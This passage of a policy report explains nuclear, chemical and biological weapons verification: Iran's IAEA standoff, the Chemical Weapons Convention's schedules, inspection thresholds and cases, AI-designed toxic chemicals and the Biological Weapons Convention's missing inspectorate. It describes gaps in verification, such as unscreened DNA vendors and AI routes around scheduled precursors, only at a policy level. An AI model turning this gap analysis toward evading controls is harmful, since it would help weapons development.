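Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that, by the same yardstick, Iran's uranium stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, and that the IAEA and Western governments believe most of the stock survived.

The IAEA says it has lost *continuity of knowledge*, the unbroken chain of measurements, seals and camera recordings that lets inspectors rely on earlier results. In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. It agreed with Grossi in September on procedures for new inspections, then declared the agreement terminated in November. In February 2026 the IAEA saw in satellite images that vehicles regularly visited the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but it could not tell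 what they were carrying. American and Israeli attacks resumed on 28 February, and inspectors stopped work again. They returned in June, but only to the Bushehr power station.

On 10 June the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The resolution repeated that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons, and called on Iran to provide inventories, design information and access without delay.

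Iran may also have an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. It declared a new one at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started. The IAEA told its members in a confidential report on 13 November that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Modified Code 3.1 would have required Iran to submit the design when it decided to build, but Iran stopped applying that rule in February 2021, the same month it stopped provisionally applying the Additional Protocol.

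Some of the lost knowledge is harder to recover than the rest. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had let the IAEA monitor its production of centrifuges, but it removed the monitoring equipment in June 2022. The IAEA (2025) concluded that it could never restore its continuous record of Iran's centrifuges and their main parts, heavy water, and uranium ore concentrate. Inspectors could weigh the ore concentrate as easily as any other uranium, but they would have nothing to compare the result with, because nobody independent recorded how much Iran made.

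For the 60 per cent uranium, inspectors do have a figure to compare, 440.9 kilograms. The uranium hardly decays on a human timescale, so the measurements from before the war will still be useful whenever inspectors return, but any hidden uranium will also remain usable in a weapon. Inspectors may not be able to explain a shortfall. If they found 400 kilograms, the missing 40.9 would contain about 24.5 kilograms of uranium-235, almost exactly one significant quantity. It might be under rubble, the bombing might have dispersed it, or Iran might have moved it to the plant that inspectors cannot locate.

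The accounts let the IAEA raise the alarm quickly and precisely, since it could state the quantity it had not checked and how long the check was overdue, but they could not get its inspectors into the sites. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that at the Board's meeting in November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspections. In a statement sent to member states the day before, Iran had blamed the attacks for the standoff and said that whatever inspectors learned would reach the United States, with no solid guarantee against its use in further attacks. Whatever Iran's other motives, a list of where a country keeps its uranium is useful to an enemy air force, and better measurement does not remove that objection.

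In its report for that meeting, the IAEA repeated its demands for information and for access to the bombed sites. It also encouraged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Grossi told the Board that in the previous quarter his inspectors had again visited only Bushehr, which runs on low-enriched fuel from Russia.

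## How the Chemical Weapons Convention lists and inspects chemicals

Chemical inspectors can't work from a very short list of materials, as nuclear inspectors do, because thousands of substances are poisonous enough to use as weapons and companies make many of them for ordinary reasons. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore wrote a ban that doesn't depend on any list. They also created a system of declarations and inspections, which mostly does depend on lists and covers far less than the ban.

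### A ban that depends on purpose

Article I forbids states to develop, make, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. Article II defines these as "toxic chemicals and their precursors, except where intended for purposes not prohibited" (copy published by Sweden's Alva Myrdal Centre). A *precursor* is an ingredient for making a toxic chemical. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

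This is the treaty's general purpose criterion. The treaty, in the University of Oslo's copy, defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, whatever its origin or method of production. It therefore already bans the use as weapons of agents that nobody has invented yet.

Article II also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to be consistent with the permitted purpose, which gives inspectors something to measure. A defence laboratory with a few grams of nerve agent can plausibly say that it is testing gas masks. If it had 20 tonnes, inspectors could reject that explanation without having to prove what the government intended. But this works best for chemicals with few peaceful uses, since a water company might have 20 tonnes of chlorine for good reasons.

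### The three schedules

The treaty's Annex on Chemicals sorts selected chemicals into three schedules, according to the danger they pose and how much industry needs them.

Schedule 1 is for chemicals that states have made or used as weapons, or could easily turn into them, and that have little or no peaceful use. It includes nerve agents such as sarin, the mustard agents and two natural toxins. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk and have industrial uses, but industry doesn't make them in large quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals are also dangerous, but industry makes them on a large scale. An example is phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and which factories now use to make plastics.

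A fourth group of plants makes chemicals that are on none of the schedules. The rules for this group cover *discrete organic chemicals*, meaning all compounds of carbon, except its oxides, its sulphides and metal carbonates, that can be identified by name, structure or registry number. This includes much of the chemical industry. The negotiators included these plants because some could switch to making weapons fairly quickly. They set a lower threshold for compounds containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because many known agents contain these elements. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

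| Category | Declare above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) | Notice and maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for protective work | All declared facilities | Agreed for each facility |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours; 96 hours on site |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours; 24 hours on site |
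| Other organic-chemical plants | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one compound with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours; 24 hours on site |

These thresholds serve a different purpose from the IAEA's significant quantities. The IAEA's figure of eight kilograms of plutonium is a rough estimate of what a state would need for a bomb. The Schedule 3 threshold mainly keeps the number of declarations manageable for companies and for the OPCW, which carries out the inspections. An amount below the threshold, such as 29 tonnes of phosgene, can still be dangerous.

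### How an inspection runs

Each government collects figures from its companies and sends the OPCW annual declarations of past and planned activity. The OPCW then picks plants to inspect. When the inspectors arrive, plant staff brief them for up to three hours on the site, its safety rules and what it makes. The inspectors then tour the plant and check its equipment, and any records they can access, against the declaration. They may ask for samples.

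At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors check that declared amounts are right, that nobody has diverted the chemicals to a forbidden use, and that the plant isn't making anything in Schedule 1. At Schedule 3 and other plants, they have less time and weaker rights to see records. They mainly confirm that the plant does what its owner declared and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals.

Companies worry that inspections will expose trade secrets, much as centrifuge operators did. The OPCW's portable analysis equipment can run in a "blinded" mode, in which the software compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and shows the inspectors only the matches. This keeps the company's other products hidden, but it also means that inspectors cannot identify a chemical that is missing from the library.

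Within 24 hours of the visit, the team discusses its preliminary findings with the plant's representatives. It then writes a report that the government can comment on. If samples go to outside laboratories, at least two analyse them.

Routine visits are rare at most sites. In a typical year before the Covid-19 pandemic the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections: 11 at Schedule 1 facilities, 42 at Schedule 2 plants, 19 at Schedule 3 plants and 169 at other organic-chemical plants. More than 4,000 sites in the last group were open to inspection, so a given site had about a 4 per cent chance of a visit:

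169 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 0.04 a year, or one visit in about 24 years

The treaty also limits how many of these visits one country can receive each year. For Schedule 3 and other plants together, the maximum is three plus 5 per cent of the country's declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can receive at most eight inspections a year and one with 1,000 at most 20, so inspectors see a smaller share of a country's industry as it grows.

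### Why chemicals are harder to count than plutonium

Unlike nuclear weapons, which require fissile material, chemical weapons do not depend on any particular chemical. If inspectors controlled one nerve agent perfectly, a government could still use another nerve agent, a mustard agent, or an industrial gas.

The schedules partly deal with this by listing families of chemicals. One entry can describe a common molecular skeleton with a range of specified variations, which covers thousands of related compounds, most of which nobody has ever made. But a chemist may still find a compound just outside a listed family that is nearly as toxic.

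Conservation is also a weaker check on chemicals than on nuclear material, because reactions can turn harmless ingredients into poisons and poisons into harmless products. Nerve agents are made of common elements, whereas making plutonium requires uranium and a reactor. An inspector can keep accounts of one chemical at one plant, as a nuclear inspector does with nuclear material, but there is no world stock of "toxic chemical" to track. The OPCW instead checks whether declared plants are doing what their owners say, which makes undeclared plants an even bigger gap than they are for the IAEA.

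### The Novichok amendment

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in a secret programme in the 1970s and 1980s. A Russian chemist revealed the programme's existence in the early 1990s, before the treaty took effect, but the agents stayed off the schedules for more than two decades, partly because governments that knew their structures were reluctant to publish them.

In March 2018 someone used a Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The attack breached the purpose ban whether or not the chemical was listed, so it was illegal even without the amendment that followed.

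*Article XV Amendments* distinguishes full amendments to the treaty from technical and administrative changes to its annexes. A full amendment needs a special conference, and a single negative vote defeats it. Changes to the schedules can be made more quickly. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate the proposal, and the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, has 90 days from receiving it to make a recommendation. If no state objects in the following 90 days, the recommendation takes effect. If one does, the full Conference decides, by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus.

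The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichoks to Schedule 1(A) on 16 October 2018, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The text published by the Government of Canada gives the date of the Director-General's evaluation as 14 December, one day before the deadline. The Council recommended adoption in January 2019.

Russia had meanwhile proposed its own additions. The Council examined them in February 2019, and one state objected to the outcome within the 90 days allowed (OPCW 2020, Chinese text). Russia then consulted the three sponsors of the other proposal and submitted a revised version in September that took account of the Director-General's evaluation. The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November. According to Chemistry World, they added five families of compounds, the first additions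 since the treaty came into force in 1997. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, after the standard 180-day wait.

The additions took 600 days to go from proposal to entry into force, which is quick for a treaty with 193 members. They bound every member, whereas states with existing safeguards agreements can decline an addition to the IAEA's list of materials. It helped that Russia wanted additions of its own, which gave both sides something to trade.

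The larger delay came before anyone proposed changing the list. The chemicals were older than the treaty, and governments knew enough to act but chose not to. The usual form of the pacing objection therefore doesn't explain why the list was out of date.

The amendment requires states to declare facilities that make these chemicals and limits their use to the narrow purposes allowed under Schedule 1. It also gives laboratories and customs officers a clearer idea of what to look for. But a government secretly making Novichoks for assassinations would not have declared them before 2020 and would be very unlikely to start afterwards.

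### Chlorine in Syria

The lists were almost no help with chlorine. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. The OPCW verified the destruction of the declared stockpile by 2014, but *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts that President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons. Some of the later attacks used chlorine.

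Chlorine is not on any of the schedules, because the world uses enormous amounts of it to treat water and make plastics. It also contains no carbon, so even a huge chlorine factory falls outside the rules for discrete organic chemicals. The negotiators could have listed it, but inspectors would have learned little from the declarations, because a cylinder going to a waterworks looks the same as one going to an airbase.

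The purpose ban did cover chlorine, which is a chemical weapon under Article II if a helicopter crew drops a cylinder of it on a block of flats. The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission in 2014, and in 2018 member states also directed the organisation to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Investigators interviewed witnesses, examined cylinders and damaged buildings, and analysed samples. In January 2023 they concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped two chlorine cylinders on Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. Assad's government and Russia rejected such findings.

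That investigation took nearly five years. A ban based on purpose is hard to evade by changing chemicals, but in this case inspectors could apply it only after people had died, by reconstructing what happened. Nuclear safeguards, by contrast, are meant to give warning before a bomb is built.

### The 2021 decision on law enforcement

Like lists, bans based on purpose need updating, but in their case it is because the exceptions can be vague. The treaty allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control, without saying exactly which ones. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic aerosol into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hostages, and more than 120 of the hostages died. Some governments feared that others would develop weapons based on such drugs and call them police equipment.

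In December 2021 the Conference decided, by 85 votes to 10, that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Russia and China voted against the decision. The Conference narrowed the permitted purpose rather than adding chemicals to the schedules, so it did not have to list every sedative and opioid that someone might turn into an aerosol. Doctors can still use the same drugs as anaesthetics.

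The decision shows that states can argue as much about the word "purpose" as about a list. It took much less drafting than a new set of chemical families, and it applies to drugs that companies have yet to develop. But it is an interpretation, and states that voted against it may dispute how far it binds them.

### The record on stockpiles and compliance

The treaty's clearest success is disarmament. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons, and the OPCW had then verified the destruction of every declared stockpile in the world, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. The work ran over a decade past the treaty's final extended deadline of 2012, mainly because burning or neutralising old munitions safely is slow and expensive. Chemicals most resembled plutonium in this part of the inspectors' work, because there was a declared quantity in a known place and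 inspectors could watch it shrink to zero.

The weak point is that a state can leave weapons undeclared. Since Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government has been helping the OPCW find what its predecessor hid. In August 2026, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Eleven years of questions and visits under the old government had not led to their destruction. As in Iraq, a change in who held power gave inspectors access to places that their formal rights had not opened.

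Member states suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021. The OPCW restored them in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Finding and destroying Syria's remaining chemical weapons will take money, and Koblentz warns that the United States has halted its funding for this work.

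The treaty covers undeclared sites through *challenge inspections*. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can block a request only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state can protect unrelated secrets, for instance by covering equipment. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

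Governments may avoid requesting a challenge inspection because they fear retaliation, having to reveal intelligence, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. A request would be well worth making if the suspected country needed more than a few days to clean up a site, as it might, but a failed inspection could make a guilty government look innocent. The power to request these inspections may have deterred some violations, but nobody can say how many, and we can learn little about how well it works from the fact that it exists.

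In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, a Schedule 3 chemical, against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies the accusation. OPCW-designated laboratories later found a riot-control agent in samples from the front line. The treaty forbids using riot-control agents as a method of warfare, but the OPCW did not assign blame. In November 2025 Russia stood for a seat on the Executive Council and lost to Slovakia, Slovenia and Ukraine, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025).

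At the same conference, a senior Chinese diplomat complained that members now vote where they used to seek consensus (China Daily, 2025). The complaint has some basis, but when the accused government or its allies can block consensus, the alternative to a vote is often no decision.

### AI-designed chemicals and automated laboratories

In a reply published in June 2025, the OPCW's Director-General told its scientific advisers that AI and other technologies were fundamentally reshaping organic chemistry and synthetic biology (OPCW, 2025). A working group of 15 experts spent 2025 studying the consequences. Their report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared in March 2026.

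The group found that thousands of potential relatives of known chemical warfare agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside present controls. AI can search among them faster than chemists can. The report cites an experiment by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, who adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model and generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic, some of them related to known agents. Someone would still have had to make the molecules and test whether they were stable and as toxic as predicted. Even so, adding a few families to the list took 600 days, which is too slow to keep up with a computer that can propose thousands of candidates.

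AI can also help plan how to make a chemical. The group says that the need for practical experience, ingredients and equipment used to hold back illicit production, and that planning tools reduce the need for experience. It warns of "blind spots" in verification if such tools find routes to known agents through unscheduled ingredients. Unlike a new agent, the final product might already be in Schedule 1, but nothing the maker bought would attract attention.

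Automated laboratories could change what inspectors should watch. In a *cloud laboratory*, customers send instructions over the internet and robots run the experiments at the provider's premises. The group cites a RAND survey that identified 15 such organisations. Customers don't need to buy the ingredients or equipment, so monitoring purchases would miss some of this work. But the chemicals are still in the provider's building, which gives regulators a physical place to oversee, although the amounts may be far below the treaty's declaration thresholds. Providers could also check who their customers are and keep records of what they order.

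None of the group's 16 recommendations is for states to change the schedules. The group suggests that the OPCW use AI to map chemicals similar to known agents and to help process declarations, with experts checking the results. It also suggests that the OPCW keep a list of companies that sell synthesis-planning tools and describe signs of misuse for national authorities. Its reluctance to propose new entries makes sense, because a published list of newly discovered poisons would help people seeking to make weapons, and the purpose ban already covers those poisons. A confidential map could still help inspectors recognise an unlisted agent after an attack or during a visit.

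The proposals for companies are weaker. The group notes that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so it can raise awareness with vendors but can't order them to screen customers. Some of the tools are open-source and run on a user's own computer, where no vendor sees the queries. National governments could impose stricter rules under their own laws.

Member states have moved more slowly than their advisers. At the November 2025 conference, 13 national delegations and the European Union spoke about emerging technologies, and the OPCW circulated two notes on its earlier AI meetings, but the conference's report records no decision on the subject.

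## Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no material to count

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors, no declaration thresholds and no equivalent of the schedules of chemicals that chemical weapons inspectors use. Its members have argued for more than thirty years about how to verify it, and much of the difficulty is that living things are even harder to account for than chemicals.

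### What Article I forbids

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war but not their possession, and several governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind. In the late 1960s Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons because talks that also covered chemical weapons were making no progress. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and the BWC opened for signature in 1972. The negotiators left out inspections partly because they thought inspections would be impractical and partly because many officials doubted the weapons were much use on a battlefield.

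In Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. Other articles require them to destroy existing weapons, not to help anyone else get them, and to pass national laws. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation.

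This is the general purpose criterion again, and it covers even undiscovered pathogens and toxins, as the independent analyst Richard Guthrie points out in *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). Its limits are less clear. In *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, written for the International Science Council, Zakaria and Naik (2025) ask whether a device that reads and alters brain activity would count as a biological weapon. They also mention "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells, which many scientists think could be catastrophic. A government that built mirror bacteria as a weapon would break Article I, but a university could build them out of curiosity without breaking it, even though an accident could do the same harm.

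Article I refers to quantities but sets no numerical limits. A vaccine factory may need hundreds of litres of a culture that a diagnostic laboratory keeps in a few vials, so the acceptable amount depends on what the owner is using it for.

### Pathogens and the six tests

Pathogens do worst on conservation. Imagine a harmless bacterium that doubles every hour in a tank at a plant that keeps nuclear-style accounts. The books would omit the main increase in the stock, which is growth. If someone removed a thousandth of the culture, the rest would replace it in about five seconds, and the next inventory would show nothing missing. With enough nutrients, the stolen sample would multiply about 17 million times in a day:

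2²⁴ ≈ 16.8 million

Laboratories count their frozen vials, whose contents don't grow, but the count stays the same if someone takes a little from a vial, grows it elsewhere and puts the vial back. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded in 2010 that the spores came from a flask at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, though a National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it. If the FBI was right, the spores came from a legal, well-documented stock, and no inventory had revealed a loss.

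There can be no biological equivalent of the 8-kilogram threshold that the IAEA uses for plutonium, because a tiny sample can be grown into a large stock and a contagious disease keeps spreading after its release. Production is also much less of an obstacle than uranium enrichment, because many pathogens occur in soil, animals and patients. No particular pathogen is necessary for a weapon, either. Zakaria and Naik warn that a watchlist of pathogens may create a false sense of security, because people can now modify seemingly harmless organisms into deadly ones.

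Measurement is less of a problem, since laboratories can identify an organism very precisely. But an organism's identity doesn't reveal what it is for. Biodefence scientists keep dangerous pathogens to test vaccines, and much of the equipment that could serve a weapons programme is also used to make medicines.

Smallpox comes closest to being a countable pathogen. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially hold the virus. But in 2014, staff clearing out a storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials of it from the 1950s. Toxins, which are poisons that living things make, are also a partial exception. They don't reproduce, so the Chemical Weapons Convention can limit two of them by weight.

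### The Soviet programme and Iraq's missing growth medium

The Soviet Union was one of the BWC's three depositaries, the governments that look after the treaty. In the 1970s it secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through a network of nominally civilian institutes called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected otherwise but couldn't prove it until scientists defected and President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) reports that Russian diplomats later returned to the tainted-meat story.

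Visits to the sites did little to settle whether their work was civilian. American and British experts toured several institutes in the early 1990s and saw equipment that looked wrong for civilian work, but their hosts had a civilian explanation for each item. In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on further visits, but the agreement broke down within a few years, before the visitors had seen Russia's military laboratories.

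UN inspectors did better in Iraq, using something like material accountancy. By 1995 they could not account for about 17 tonnes of imported growth medium, the nutrient that laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraq's hospitals needed only a small fraction of that. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme.

The method worked in Iraq because the inspectors could get suppliers' records and had sweeping powers from the Security Council, and because Iraq had little civilian use for so much growth medium. In a country with a large pharmaceutical industry, 17 tonnes could go unnoticed amid ordinary use.

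### VEREX and the draft protocol

In 1991 the BWC's members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was technically possible. The group examined 21 measures, from satellite images and declarations to inspections and sampling. It concluded in 1993 that no single measure would be enough but that combinations could help. Ward calls the group's results "vague and inconclusive", but they were positive enough for a special conference in 1994 to order negotiations on a legally binding protocol.

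The negotiations began in 1995, with about 55 states taking part. The main proposals were:

- mandatory declarations of the most relevant sites and activities, such as biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and work with listed pathogens
- a small number of visits to randomly chosen declared sites
- procedures for clarifying doubtful declarations, including visits if letters and meetings failed
- investigations of suspected use and of suspect facilities
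- a small permanent organisation to run the system

Russia proposed threshold quantities of pathogens and toxins, below which inspectors would presume that a facility was complying. Critics called these thresholds "safe harbors", because a government could keep a weapons programme just under them. Ward suspects that Russia intended this, and reports that a Canadian delegate asked sarcastically whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it didn't know what the words meant. The proposal was unsound whatever Russia's motive, because a stock below the threshold on inspection day could be far above it soon afterwards.

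Other disputes were more about trade and aid than biology. Iran, China, India and Pakistan led an effort to loosen export controls on biological equipment, and many developing countries wanted binding promises of aid. By 2001 the working draft was 343 pages long and full of brackets marking disagreements. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, replaced it with a 218-page compromise.

### The American rejection

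On 25 July 2001 the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that Washington would not accept the compromise, even with changes. In his speech, published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argued that a full inventory of facilities would never be accurate, because the United States alone had "thousands, if not the tens of thousands" of potentially relevant ones, and their number and locations kept changing.

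Mahley also explained why the chemical weapons model wouldn't work for biological weapons. The immediate ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants, which are recognisable because the substances are toxic and corrosive. Omitting such a plant from a country's declaration is suspicious. Almost any sizeable biological facility, by contrast, could be diverted to weapons work. The protocol would therefore cover an almost random selection of sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating. The visits could also expose trade secrets and biodefence work. American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and decided that even those would not produce reliable information.

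Within weeks, three British academics replied in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001). They argued that a typical developed country would have to declare only tens of facilities, chosen for their relevance. They accused the United States of comparing the protocol with perfect verification rather than with the real alternative, a treaty with no visits at all. They also found the US complaints hard to reconcile with the country's record in the talks. The United States had helped write the mandate and had submitted only 16 of more than 450 working papers.

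Mahley was counting sites that could do the work, while Pearson and colleagues were counting sites that would have to be declared, so the two estimates don't conflict. Suppose a country has 5,000 capable facilities, declares 50 and receives five visits a year. Mahley's point is that a government could put its weapons programme in one of the other 4,950. The reply is that the declared 50 would include many of the best-equipped sites, so a violator would have to work somewhere less convenient and hide the programme from its own scientists and from foreign intelligence. The protocol would also have allowed investigations at undeclared sites.

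In November 2001 a senior US official, John Bolton, added that the protocol would give violators a "safe harbor" by certifying them as compliant. In *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002) answered that violators would probably refuse to join, since membership would raise their chance of exposure. That reply somewhat weakens their own case, because if violators stayed out, inspectors would mostly visit innocent countries, although a refusal to join would at least attract attention. They also asked why the United States had not used the existing procedures against the countries it accused. Cuba had used them in 1997, when it alleged that an American aircraft had spread a crop pest, but the members who examined the complaint could not reach a definite conclusion.

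Ward thinks the talks would have failed anyway, because several states were insisting on terms that Western governments could not accept. But delegations speaking for more than 50 of the participating states had just endorsed the chairman's text as the basis for a decision. The group broke up on 18 August without agreeing even on a final report (Rissanen 2001, *A Turning Point to Nowhere?*).

The United States proposed other measures that autumn, including national criminal laws, a UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks and a code of conduct for scientists. Pearson and colleagues had predicted in August that no other route would strengthen the treaty in the foreseeable future. In the 25 years since, no other route has strengthened verification.

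### Voluntary returns

In 1986, the convention's members agreed to submit annual forms called *confidence-building measures*, which they expanded in 1991. Governments use them to report on high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and past weapons work. Submitting them is politically but not legally binding, and nobody checks the answers.

Pearson and colleagues called the returns "patchy and variable" in 2001. For decades, fewer than half the members submitted one in a typical year. The number rose to roughly a hundred a year in the early 2020s, a little over half the membership. A missing return is weak evidence of anything, because many of the countries that don't submit one are small and have few officials to fill in the forms.

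Researchers at VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification, and King's College London applied the IAEA's method of mapping the routes by which a state could get a weapon to hypothetical biological programmes, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. For each step, they listed what an outsider might observe and checked whether the existing forms would capture it. They found practical gaps in the forms. Every route to a nuclear weapon passes through uranium or plutonium, so analysts know where to look, but biological routes have no such common point.

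Zakaria and Naik propose grading countries on a scale rather than judging them simply compliant or non-compliant, because they consider it impossible to verify all biological research. The grades would draw on indicators such as unusual outbreaks, odd purchases and sudden work on vaccines, and would separate governments that lack capacity from those that are deliberately cheating. However, the indicators are ambiguous, because a country preparing for a natural epidemic would also buy equipment and develop vaccines in a hurry.

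### The Working Group since 2022

In 2022 the members put verification back on the agenda and set up a Working Group to strengthen the treaty. Its mandate, quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), requires it to adopt its conclusions by consensus, so any member can block them. The group aimed to finish in 2025, but its December session that year closed without a final report, according to CBW Events (2025).

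CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had formally agreed 90.6 per cent of the draft by the second day of the August 2026 session. By the end, 93.5 per cent was formally or provisionally agreed. These figures overstate how close the group was to finishing, because the remaining text contained the hardest disputes and every agreed paragraph lapses if the whole report fails.

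Delegates disagreed about whether to mention "legally-binding" verification measures. In February the United States had wanted future talks to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban having biological weapons and require members to destroy them. Others wanted to cover more of the treaty, and some wanted to include its promises of scientific cooperation. The chairman set aside the question of where the new bodies would need consensus. The United States also opposed letting a trust fund accept money from non-members such as the European Union. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the EU couldn't. The long-running dispute over export controls also continued.

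Even if delegates agreed on the whole draft, it would not create an inspectorate. It provides for mechanisms for scientific advice and international cooperation, and for a new working group to discuss compliance and verification after the 2027 Review Conference. On the last day in August, delegates agreed on some topics for that group, including agents and toxins, "including quantities", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group may therefore have to revisit the problem that made Russia's thresholds fail.

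The Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference warned that failure could send the process "back to square one". The tenth session, the last under the group's mandate, opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. In a video message on the opening day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the treaty still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

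### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC and would pioneer an AI verification system for it. This was a change from 2001, when the US government argued that no inspection system could work. Trump did not explain what data the system would use or who would run it.

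At the Working Group's August 2026 session, the United States and Germany held a side event on AI tools for the BWC. The programme, published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, separated near-term practical uses from longer-term opportunities "once AI models are more mature" and the necessary data is more available. One speaker came from the University of Hamburg, where researchers are developing a model to monitor industrial fermentation. It would detect whether a bacterial strain's "fingerprint" differed from the expected one, without revealing the company's process. UNIDIR describes the work as early-stage.

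AI could certainly help to compare national returns with scientific papers, purchases and satellite images. But illicit programmes are rare, and that makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose a system examines 10,000 facilities, two of which are illicit. It catches both and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest:

False alarms = 9,998 × 1% ≈ 100

Share of alarms that are correct = 2 ÷ 102 ≈ 2%

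Someone would then have to visit about a hundred sites to find the two, and the BWC has no inspectors to send. A real system might also do worse than this one, because developers have only a few confirmed weapons programmes to test it against. Better software therefore makes inspectors more useful but doesn't replace them.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Synthetic DNA may be the nearest thing to a material target in biology. Researchers routinely order it from specialist companies, which build the sequence the customer specifies. Many of these companies compare each order with databases of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

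DNA easily passes the measurability test because a company must know its exact sequence to make it. It fails the necessity test because pathogens also exist in nature and in freezers, and the conservation test because laboratories can copy DNA once they have it. The only good time to screen an order is therefore before it ships, which makes screening more like an export licence than the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material.

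Screening coverage is incomplete. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, promise to screen orders and, by a common estimate, hold about 80 per cent of the market. A customer who wanted to avoid screening could go to a company outside the group. Benchtop machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory also bypass screening unless manufacturers build it into them.

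The BWC doesn't mention screening, and the rules differ between countries. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision within 90 days, but officials missed the deadline. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the EU. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, offers companies free screening software and a map of the rules, which UNIDIR says span more than fifty regulatory frameworks.

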